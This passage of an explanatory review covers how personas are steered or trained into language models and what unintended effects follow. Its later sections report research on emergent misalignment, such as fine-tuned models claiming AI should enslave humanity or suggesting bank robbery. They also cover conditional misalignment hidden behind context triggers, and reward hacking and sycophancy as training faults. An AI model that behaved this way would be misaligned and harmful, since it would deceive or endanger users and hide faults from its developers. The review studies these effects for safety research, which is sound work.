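The editor is sceptical as well as blunt, so it needs at least two vectors. Adding them is simple if they are at right angles, because neither then moves the activation in the other's direction. In the example, a scepticism vector of (−1, 4) would be at right angles to the bluntness vector, (4, 1). If scepticism were (1, 3) instead, adding it would also add about 41% as much bluntness as the bluntness vector does, making the editor blunter than the developer intended.

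Feng and colleagues made vectors for both ends of each of the Big Five traits and reported that the vectors were close enough to perpendicular to be combined by addition and subtraction. For example, adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Some vectors overlapped, such as those for "nervous" and "careless". Some traits were also harder to induce than others. Doubling the standard steering strength raised the score for "self-interested" only from 8 to 21, but raised the score for "careless" from 3 to 96.

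On PersonalityBench, a set of questions about everyday situations, the single-trait vectors averaged 9.60 on Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning averaged 9.61, a one-adjective prompt 8.39, and a prompt with a fuller description of the trait 9.43. The fuller description therefore removes most of the vectors' advantage over prompting.

In another method, the model reads the conversation before each reply and chooses how much of each trait to add or remove. The editor could then drop its bluntness when a user needs comfort. Judges preferred these replies to the same model's unsteered ones 73% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. Feng and colleagues didn't test whether describing the chosen adjustments in words would have worked as well.

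Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, found that simply combining the vectors for different traits fails. They apply each trait's vector at a different layer. The first vector changes the activations that reach the later layers, but the developer made the second from a model without that change, so it may no longer point in the right direction. They therefore make the vectors in order, training each new one on activations that already include the earlier vectors at random strengths.

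Hoppe and colleagues aimed for high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness on scales from 1 to 5. The new method lowered agreeableness from 4.00 to 2.62, while separately made vectors lowered it only to 3.61. The new method also damaged the text less. Perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a language model to predict, rose from 10 to 15 with the new method and to 27 with the separate vectors. They included no prompted model in this comparison. Their scores also came from sentences the model wrote about itself in answer to a questionnaire, which are weak evidence of behaviour, as explained in the section on testing.

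The disagreement over simple addition may arise partly because Feng and colleagues added their vectors together at one layer, while Hoppe and colleagues spread theirs over several. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites other work that also found that the Big Five directions overlap, and avoids the problem by making one vector for the whole combination. A developer could do the same for the editor by contrasting replies that are both blunt and sceptical with replies that are neither, but they could then no longer adjust the two traits separately.

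### Steering three attention heads

Most steering acts on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The stream carries facts, grammar and the conversation's topic along with the character. Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering there also amplifies information unrelated to the trait, so they looked for the parts of the network where the character first appears.

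Researchers made a separate persona vector from each attention head's output and measured how much it contributed to the layer's overall persona vector. In each model, the same three heads in a single layer stood out for all six traits (layer 20 for Qwen2.5 7B, layer 14 for Llama 3.1 8B). When the researchers used a system prompt to elicit a trait in Qwen and switched off the top heads in a few layers, the trait weakened sharply but the text stayed coherent. Prompts therefore seem to work partly through the same heads that steering can target.

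Steering only the three heads usually produced a stronger trait at the same level of coherence. With coherence of at least 80, humour in Qwen averaged 61 out of 100 when steering the three heads and 18 when steering the residual stream at the usual point. Izawa and colleagues tested each trait in both directions, and steering the three heads came first in 11 of 12 cases on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

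The experiments compared places to steer and didn't directly compare steering with prompting, but in half of the tests a system prompt asked for a trait while the vector pushed against it. In those tests, steering the three heads could remove most traits almost completely without making the text incoherent. A vector that pushes against bluntness could presumably override the editor's prompt in the same way. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers, so a developer would have to search for them again in each new model.

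## Training a character into the weights

Adding the same steering vector at every token changes only a layer's bias. Training can change every weight in the network, so it can reproduce much more of what a system prompt does. It still can't reproduce a prompt exactly, and we can see why by looking at a single layer.

### A prompt as a temporary weight change

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result for each token separately. The feed-forward part first multiplies its input by a grid of weights, W. This input is A when the system prompt is in the text and A′ when it isn't. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) worked out which change to W would have the same effect as the prompt.

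With the changed weights, A′ has to give the result that A gives with the original ones:

(W + ΔW)A′ = WA

Subtracting WA′ from both sides leaves ΔW·A′ = W(A − A′). Many grids satisfy this equation. The one that changes the weights least is:

ΔW = W(A − A′)A′ᵀ / |A′|²

Here A′ᵀ is A′ written as a row, and |A′|² is the squared length of A′. Multiplying the formula by A′ gives W(A − A′), as required, because A′ᵀA′ equals |A′|² and the two cancel.

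Suppose W is the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged. The input is A′ = (1, 0) without the prompt, and the prompt adds 0.5 to the second number, giving A = (1, 0.5). Then A − A′ = (0, 0.5) and |A′|² = 1, so ΔW has rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0). W + ΔW has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), and it turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.5), just as the prompt did.

Suppose another token's input without the prompt is (0, 1). Multiplying it by ΔW gives (0, 0), so the update has no effect on this token. The same is true of any input at right angles to A′. But the real prompt would probably affect this token too, perhaps moving its input to (0.3, 1), and reproducing that change takes a different update, with rows (0, 0.3) and (0, 0).

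A developer could add the two updates together to reproduce the prompt's effect on both tokens. The combined grid would also shift a third input, (1, 1), by (0.3, 0.5). The prompt would probably shift that input differently, because attention draws on the prompt differently at each token. A prompt therefore acts like a new temporary weight change for every input, which one fixed change can only approximate.

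Dherin and colleagues call such an approximation a "thought patch". They computed the exact updates for up to 100 sample inputs and found the single change that best fitted them all. The more samples they used, the better the patch worked on new inputs. They tried this only on a one-layer model that fits straight-line relationships between numbers, a much simpler task than producing a persona.

The derivation above leaves out the skip connection, a path that carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output. With it included, the equivalent change also includes an added vector, much like a steering vector. The model never computes these updates. The equation holds even for a network with random weights, so it doesn't show that a prompted model is learning in any sense beyond this equivalence.

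### Context distillation

Context distillation is a practical way to approximate a prompt with a fixed change. As described earlier, Askell and colleagues trained a copy of their model to give, without the fourteen sample conversations, the probabilities that the original gave with them. The training minimises this loss:

L(θ) = D_KL( P(X | C) ‖ P_θ(X) )

P(X | C) comes from the original model with the prompt C, and P_θ(X) comes from the copy without the prompt. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single token, it is the sum of p·log(p/q) over the vocabulary, where p is the original's probability and q is the copy's. Suppose the prompted editor starts its reply with "Cut" 80% of the time and "Lovely" 20% of the time, while the unprompted copy does the reverse. The divergence is 0.8·log(4) + 0.2·log(1/4), or about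 0.83. It falls to zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) gives a more general form, in which the model that supplies the answers (the teacher) and the model being trained (the student) can have different prompts. The teacher might get the editor's whole prompt while the student gets one line of it. The developer can also process the teacher's answers before training the student on them.

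*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the prompted model sets an upper limit on what the copy can learn. If the prompt produces an editor that gives in too easily, the copy will learn to give in too. The paper also warns that this kind of training may make replies less varied, though it is promoting a competing method.

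The copy also learns only from the texts in its training set, much as a thought patch is fitted only to its sample inputs. A developer who distils the editor's prompt using only poems can't be sure how the copy will handle a business report.

### How Open Character Training works

*Open Character Training* builds on distillation and was the first public version of a method that AI companies had been using privately. The researchers trained eleven personas into each of three small chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

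They started by writing a constitution for each persona, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". One for the editor might include "I name the worst fault in a draft first, because the writer will lose readers over it".

The teacher was a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air. Its system prompt contained the constitution, a description of the assistant as a new AI system with a deep desire to express these traits, and an instruction not to mention the traits. The researchers also started the teacher's private reasoning with a sentence about wanting its reply to fit its character. The student answered the same questions without these instructions. The questions came from an existing general collection and a new set designed to bring out each statement in the constitution.

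This gave pairs of replies. For the editor, the teacher might write "Cut this sentence" where the student writes "What a great start!" The researchers then trained the student with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the teacher's reply relative to the student's own. In its standard form, the loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

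Here x is the question, y⁺ is the teacher's reply and y⁻ is the student's. π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. Each fraction measures how much more likely a reply has become. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β, which was set to 0.1, determines how large a difference the training requires.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of "Cut this sentence" by 6 and lowers that of "What a great start!" by 4. The difference is 10, which becomes 1 when multiplied by β, and the loss falls to 0.31. At a difference of 30, the loss is only 0.05, so further training on that pair can reduce it very little.

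The loss depends only on the difference, which can grow even while both replies become less likely. The researchers added a small term that rewards the model for raising the probability of the teacher's reply itself, and a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

They used LoRA, which freezes each grid of original weights, W, and trains a separate grid, ΔW, to add to it. Each ΔW was a sum of 64 products of a column and a row. The prompt's update for one token, derived above, needs only one such product. Unlike a steering vector, ΔW changes different inputs by different amounts.

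### Training on the model's own reflections

The second stage, introspection, uses text that the newly trained student writes about itself. With the constitution back in its system prompt, the student answered each of ten requests 1,000 times, such as to write a Wikipedia-style biography of itself or a letter to an older version of itself. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then removed the constitution from these 12,000 texts and trained the student to reproduce them.

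The student is meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. The nonchalant Llama, for example, wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The effect can also appear in responses to ordinary requests. When asked for a haiku after the preference stage, the humorous Llama still wrote about snow, much as the original model had. After introspection, its haiku began "My thoughts are popcorn".

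*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space*, a September 2026 draft, describes 134 adapters, each trained on one trait with a version of the same recipe. The weight changes from the introspection stage shared one direction, whatever the trait. Pushing the original model along that direction replaced advice to the user with lines such as "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now". First-person replies in character rose from none to 46%. Introspection still strengthened the intended trait in eight of ten comparisons, so it seems both to strengthen the trait and to make the model more likely to reply in the first person as a character.

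Training a model to talk like a person can itself have harmful side effects. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that even a neutral adapter, trained on first-person replies with no particular belief behind them, made Llama 3.1 8B suggest seeking help 33 percentage points less often to users in distress.

### Telling a trained model to drop the act

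*Open Character Training* tested how deeply its personas were ingrained by adding one of eight instructions to each of 500 ordinary requests. Some told the model to ignore any role-play, and others asked for a neutral tone. A small classifier guessed which of the eleven personas the model had been using in each reply. The researchers scored the classifier by F1, which is 1 when every guess is right and about 0.09 for random guessing.

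Prompted personas were the most brittle and often went back to sounding like the Assistant. Steered personas held up much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Trained personas had the highest average score, and introspection raised it further.

The wording of the instructions explains part of this. "Only respond in a way that feels most like you" returns a prompted model to the Assistant character, but a model trained to be poetic can follow it by writing more poetry. The test is good evidence that training changed the model's default manner, which is what the researchers wanted to know. It is weaker evidence that the model would keep that manner when a user asks for a different one. A high score isn't always desirable, since a user who asks for a neutral tone usually has a reason.

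Prompting may also have done unusually badly because of the models tested. Llama 3.1 8B, as noted earlier, rarely follows the system prompt when the user contradicts it. Leading models do so far more often, so they would probably keep a prompted persona through more of these instructions.

Another test checked whether the trained model could return to its persona after an out-of-character reply. The original model answered a question in its usual manner, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply.

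| F1 on the second reply | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| With introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

This is the clearest evidence that introspection helps. Without it, the model more often reverted to the Assistant's character after the Assistant's earlier reply. The researchers didn't run this test on prompted or steered models.

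A judge model also chose the more coherent of two replies in the same persona. Trained models beat prompted ones in 89% of comparisons on Llama and 93% on Qwen, but in only 57% on Gemma, where the margin of error includes an even split. Trained models beat steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the teacher, so it may have preferred replies that resembled its own.

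*Side Effects of Character Training* compared the same Qwen adapters with the same constitutions used as system prompts. Judges read replies to moral dilemmas and chose the one that better fitted a constitution. Prompts worked very well for humour, nonchalance, poetry and sarcasm. For the mathematical persona, training raised the score by 223 points, while the prompt lowered it by 26.

The study also gave trained models a system prompt for a different character, using three characters in every combination. Training accounted for 78.5% of the variation in scores and the prompt for 21.5%, so a company that trains a character into a model also limits what its customers can do with a prompt. Training accounted for 95% of the variation in how loving the replies were, but only 43% in how misaligned they were, and a loving prompt undid most of the effect of misaligned training.

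Personascope reports a contrary result, in which its prompted Voldemort was deeper than its fine-tuned one. The section on choosing a method compares the two results.

### Revealed preferences

To find out what training has done to a character, *Open Character Training* infers traits from the model's choices rather than from questionnaires, which work poorly for the reasons given in the section on testing. A system prompt names two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and tells the model to choose one and adopt it without saying which. The model then answers a real user's request, and a judge decides which trait the reply shows.

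The researchers collected 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits and converted them into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A trait rated 200 points above another should be chosen over it about 76% of the time. Comparing the scores before and after training shows which traits the model has come to favour and which it now avoids.

Training on the "loving" constitution made the scores more spread out, meaning that the models had stronger preferences. It also made the models more alike, raising the average correlation between the three models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. Before training, for example, Qwen leaned towards methodical and formal replies and Gemma towards excitable ones.

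Traits opposed to the ones in the constitutions also fell in the ranking, although the constitutions described only the traits the researchers wanted. A developer could use the ranking to see when a constitution needs rewriting, for example if "cruel" rose along with "blunt".

The scores don't prove that the model chose anything. A model that ignored the instruction and wrote in its usual style would still produce a ranking, because the judge has to name one of the two traits. The ranking would reflect the model's style rather than its preferences, though it would still be based on behaviour and not self-reports.

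### What training costs in ability

*Open Character Training* reports that character training doesn't reduce general ability, and that only the deliberately misaligned persona caused notable losses. Its figures only partly support this. The table gives accuracy in percent for two benign personas, "flourishing" (a candid assistant that puts humanity's good first) and "loving".

| Test and model | Before | Flourishing | Loving |
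|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 |
| MMLU, Llama | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 |
| MMLU, Qwen | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| MMLU, Gemma | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 |

Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by about seven points with each persona. The standard errors are just over one point, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The result fits poorly with the flourishing persona's description, which includes telling hard truths. That persona also lowered Llama's score on all five tests in the study, though each drop was small.

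Other scores rose, and Qwen gained more than ten points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns. Training on a persona is unlikely to have improved its reasoning that much, so these scores may partly reflect how the model handles a test's format. The same could be true of the drop on TruthfulQA, where the researchers compared the probabilities of preset answers instead of asking the model to write its own.

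The figures show no general collapse in the model's abilities, but they don't justify assuming that training it to have a pleasant character doesn't harm them. All five tests use fixed answers, so they also can't show whether the model has become worse at writing or programming.

### Outside the chat window

A trained character can weaken when the model does a different kind of work. *character trained models can struggle to generalise* describes a test of ten of the released personas. In ordinary chat, the classifier recognised them with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.94. The researchers then ran the same models as agents, with a long system prompt and a set of tools, and classified the emails the agents sent. The scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55, still well above those of untrained models.

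The classifier was trained on chat replies, so it may have missed some personas in emails. In a follow-up experiment, the models drafted emails without the agent instructions and tools. Most of the drop came from the agent setup, and a smaller part came from the emails.

Some of this loss is welcome. A user who asks a sarcastic assistant to write to a landlord probably doesn't want a sarcastic letter. But the developers didn't choose where the character would fade, and a trait that matters, such as honesty, could fade too, so anyone who trains a character for an agent should test whether it persists when the model runs as that agent.

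### Adjustable traits

Because an adapter is a separate set of numbers, a developer can multiply it by a strength s before adding it:

new weights = W + s·ΔW

The model is unchanged at s = 0 and has the full trained character at s = 1. For two traits, the developer adds s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂, so the editor could have separate settings for bluntness and scepticism.

*Personality Vector* (2025) used this kind of arithmetic to vary the strength of traits and combine them without further training. Its vectors are the differences between a trained model's weights and those of the original model, and they also worked when added to other models derived from the same original. *Persona Cartography* (2026) trained adapters to raise or lower each of the Big Five traits in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Higher settings mostly produced more of the trait, and the effects of combined adapters roughly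 added up. Scores on ability tests held up at moderate settings. The agreeableness adapters also affected sycophancy, so agreeableness is an obvious trait to adjust in an editor that gives in too easily.

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space*, a draft on 134 adapters, found that traits combined much less neatly. In ten mixtures, the typical error was 53% of the change that simple addition predicted. If two adapters together should have raised a score by one point, the result was typically off by about half a point. The draft is unfinished and used a single model with 4 billion parameters, so it doesn't overturn the larger study, but it is reason enough to test every mixture as well as its parts.

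The draft also compared how training and prompting change the model's activations. An adapter and a system prompt for the same trait moved the activations about equally far and in related directions. Together they moved the activations further towards the trait than either did alone, but by less than the sum of their separate effects.

Training can also make a persona harder to elicit. *LLM Persona Unlearning* aims to change the weights so that a model won't express a chosen persona even when the system prompt includes a description of it and an instruction to adopt it. This would suit a company that lets customers write their own prompts but never wants its model to play, say, a recruiter for a terrorist group.

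### What AI companies say about their own training

Companies have published much less about their methods than about the characters they want. *Open Character Training* says Anthropic trains for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness through Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques replies against written principles. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how they should behave. According to the 2026 RLHF Book lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic has also confirmed that it used supervised training on a "soul document" describing Claude's character.

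*Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* applies the preference stage of the public recipe to GPT-4.1 as a stand-in for Anthropic's method, and acknowledges that nobody outside the company knows the method's exact details. The public results are therefore only indirect evidence about how deep Claude's character is, particularly since the models in *Open Character Training* had at most 8 billion parameters.

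In *Opening the black box of character training*, Lambert (2025), a co-author of that paper, writes that early character training could be as simple as deleting "As an AI language model" from the training data by hand. In his experience, putting a character into a model is easy, and the hard part is making data that matches what the developer intended. If every example for the editor is a harsh review, nothing in the data trains the model to respond differently to a condolence letter.

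## How training changes character beyond what was intended

A developer who deletes the editor's prompt gets the Assistant back in the next conversation. Training can affect every conversation, including ones the developer didn't mean to change. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's models, starting with GPT-5.1, put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The habit was strongest in the Nerdy personality, which works through a system prompt and accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

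OpenAI found that the reward it had used to train the Nerdy style favoured words for creatures such as goblins. It had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Some of the model's replies that mentioned goblins also ended up in later training data. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures even more often, though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI then added an instruction against mentioning them to the prompt of its coding tool.

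A system prompt may only partly hide what training has changed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model without a system prompt to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse lowered the acceptance rate to 26%, whereas the original model accepted none.

### Insecure code and a malicious assistant

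In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a more serious case when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with replies containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. According to a Japanese summary by Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

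They also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment, so the flawed code can't explain the effect by itself. The effect seems to depend on what the reply implies about its author, since secretly adding a flaw to someone's program suggests malice and supplying one for a class doesn't.

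Other researchers have reproduced the effect with very different data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports it in models trained on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice didn't do this. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers also caused misalignment, although a reward carries far less information than a written example. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025) reports some misalignment even from training on harmless but odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

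The size of the effect is less certain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that training on human-written documents didn't reliably cause the effect, while training on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. Rates from purpose-built datasets may therefore overstate the risk from ordinary ones.

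The spread follows a pattern. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly models showed a behaviour in the subject they were trained on and in other subjects. After a standard rescaling of the percentages, the results for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes fell close to a single line. Gentler training reduced the spread mostly because the model also learned less of the intended behaviour. For unsafe behaviour, training only the later layers worked better, because the model still learned the narrow task but carried less of it into other subjects.

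### Bird names and a chatbot called Pangolin

Training can also change the period a character seems to live in. In another study by Betley and colleagues, summarised by Marks and colleagues, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. The persona selection model's explanation is that somebody who uses such names is most likely from the nineteenth century.

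Old-fashioned vocabulary alone would be weak evidence of such a persona. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) scores a similar persona more strictly. One of its criteria is whether the model gives a nineteenth-century date as the current date, and an evasive answer does not count.

Training on descriptions of a character can change how a model plays it, even without examples of the character's behaviour. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models on statements about seven invented chatbots, including that one called Pangolin answers in German. The training data contained no German replies from Pangolin, and the test prompt named Pangolin without mentioning German, so to pass, the model had to use the description from training to reply in German.

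Training GPT-3 on 300 copies of each chatbot's description didn't work. Its accuracy across the seven chatbots was at most 6%, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. Training it on 300 paraphrases of each description instead raised accuracy to 17%. Larger models did better, and even small ones could learn to recall a description, but the small ones were worse at acting on it.

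Such knowledge can also affect which rewards a model finds during training. Berglund and colleagues trained a small Llama model to write film reviews as Pangolin, with a modest reward for positive reviews and a much larger one for writing in German. A model that had previously been trained on text about Pangolin was writing in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. A model without that earlier training never found the larger reward. Afterwards, the first model also tended to answer in German when the prompt named other chatbots.

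### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what changes inside an emergently misaligned model. This second network breaks activations down into features, each with its own direction. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after training on bad data, picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each one.

The feature that most strongly controls misalignment is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. It also responds to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several other strong features represent sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Some of the misaligned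 reasoning models also produced private reasoning that referred to another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model has already learned such characters from its training text. Strengthening one of them makes the bad advice more likely, which is the goal of the training, but it also brings out the character's other habits. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the model's answers on their misalignment test had not yet changed, so a developer could use the feature as an early warning.

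Experiments on other models support this account. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models, and steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions that exist before fine-tuning and are common to four unrelated subjects. Removing them from the activations throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to the model before fine-tuning raised it to as much as 45.4%. These results are good evidence that the directions cause the behaviour, but calling them a persona is an interpretation based largely on the kinds of text that activate them.

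### Repairs that leave the character behind

Wang and colleagues apparently reversed the damage with only about 120 examples of secure code, which removed nearly all the misaligned answers. Correct health advice did almost as well. However, *An Emergent Mirage* found that in its own experiments, such quick recoveries came largely from differences in reply length.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model can seem aligned until a prompt resembles its training data. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual test questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer in a code template, the rate was 25%. In a similar experiment, they trained a model on harmless recipes mixed with poisonous recipes for fish. It behaved well when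 a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

They call this conditional misalignment. The model keeps the bad character but shows it mainly in contexts that resemble the bad data. A developer who doesn't know what was wrong with the data is unlikely to think of the right test. Training on 10,000 ordinary examples after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two, and left 0.41% of answers misaligned with the coding prompt.

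### A new character or a stronger habit?

Training may strengthen whatever behaviour it rewards, and some of that behaviour may carry over to other tasks. This would be a simpler explanation than a change of persona. Betley and colleagues suggested something similar, according to an English summary by Nature Asia, but said it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads.

The simpler explanation is enough for the goblins, since OpenAI rewarded a word and the word spread. OpenAI tracked only the creature words, so we can't tell whether the rest of the Nerdy character spread too. The simpler explanation fits the security-class control less well, because there the model practised writing the same insecure code without becoming malicious. It also doesn't explain why training on bird names led a model to say there are 38 states, because nothing in the training rewarded outdated facts.

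Other researchers look for the cause in the training process. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that models become broadly misaligned because that is easier to learn than misbehaving in only one subject. This would explain why the change is broad, but not why the model comes to resemble a villain or a Victorian. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activations from before fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. This is consistent with fine-tuning bringing out a character the model had already learned, but also with a habit spreading to whatever the model represents in a similar way.

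*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad data also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. If so, the model might become more malicious by default and also worse at playing the editor. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) leaves open which explanation is right. The persona explanation best accounts for the surprising cases, while a spreading habit is enough to explain a verbal tic. A developer should probably expect both kinds of change.

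### Inoculation prompting

If bad data changes a model's character because of what it implies about the speaker, a developer can keep the data and try to change the implication. Two groups published this idea in October 2025 under the name inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, trains as usual, and leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

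Tan and colleagues used system prompts during training to reduce unwanted traits in the trained model. In one experiment, they used maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, which normally teach a model both habits. To teach only the capitals, they put "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt of every training example. When tested without that prompt, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. For three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment, and the models still learned the narrow task.

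The likely reason is that the instruction makes the training reply less surprising, so training has less to change. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how much of a reply the instruction accounts for:

A = log π₀(y | x, C_s) − log π₀(y | x, C₀)

Here π₀ is the model before training, y is the reply, x is the request, C_s is the context with the instruction and C₀ is the context without it. Suppose the model would write a certain piece of insecure code 1% of the time normally and 60% of the time when asked to. The code's surprisal, −log π₀, is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.5 with it. A is the difference, 4.1, which leaves only 0.5 for training to reduce.

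This suggests choosing the instruction that best brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested that rule on reward hacking (here, writing code that passes the visible test without solving the problem), sycophancy and other faults. In four of five cases, instructions that elicited the fault more strongly also tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. The rule failed on a base model that didn't already follow instructions.

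*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported reductions of 75% to 90% in a realistic reinforcement learning setup and has started using the method to train Claude.

### Where inoculation fails

Small changes in wording can make inoculation prompting much less effective. Wichers and colleagues reduced sycophancy by telling the model during training to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct, but telling it to "respond" that way worked much less well. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that on a rebuilt version of this test, inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake.

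The unwanted character can also return. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. The model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the format those answers used. When they trained it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and then tested it without the instruction, it almost never did so in nine of ten runs. But restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often made the model call itself Hitler. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts that revive a behaviour tend to produce activations close to those of the original instruction, which may help developers find such prompts.

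Anthropic's models differ in that they learn from replies they wrote themselves under the instruction, and they reason before answering. Both differences probably help. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own false trivia answers, the inoculation prompt later triggered misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, but neither change eliminated the misalignment.

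In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) offer another explanation for part of the method's success. Any fixed prompt used during training can tie what the model learns to that prompt, so both unwanted and wanted behaviour can fade when the prompt is removed. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) therefore adds the instruction to only some examples and gives the others neutral prompts. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the instruction with a newly learned word. The table shows its results on one task for two models, where lower leakage means less of the unwanted trait.

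| Training method | Leakage, Qwen | Wanted trait kept, Qwen | Leakage, OLMo | Wanted trait kept, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.89 | 90% | 0.43 | 50% |
| Instruction on every example | 0.29 | 19% | 0.42 | 26% |
| Instruction on some examples | 0.14 | 96% | 0.24 | 49% |
| New word | 0.12 | 99% | 0.22 | 49% |

With ordinary inoculation, Qwen lost most of the wanted trait and OLMo got almost no protection. Both newer methods did better, but a special word can also become a trigger for misalignment. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which used a "quarantine" token, mentioning quarantine raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51.

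### The prompt in the training data

Inoculation adds a prompt during training so that the weights have less to learn, much as preventative steering does with a vector. This is close to the reverse of context distillation, which removes a prompt so that the weights learn its effect.

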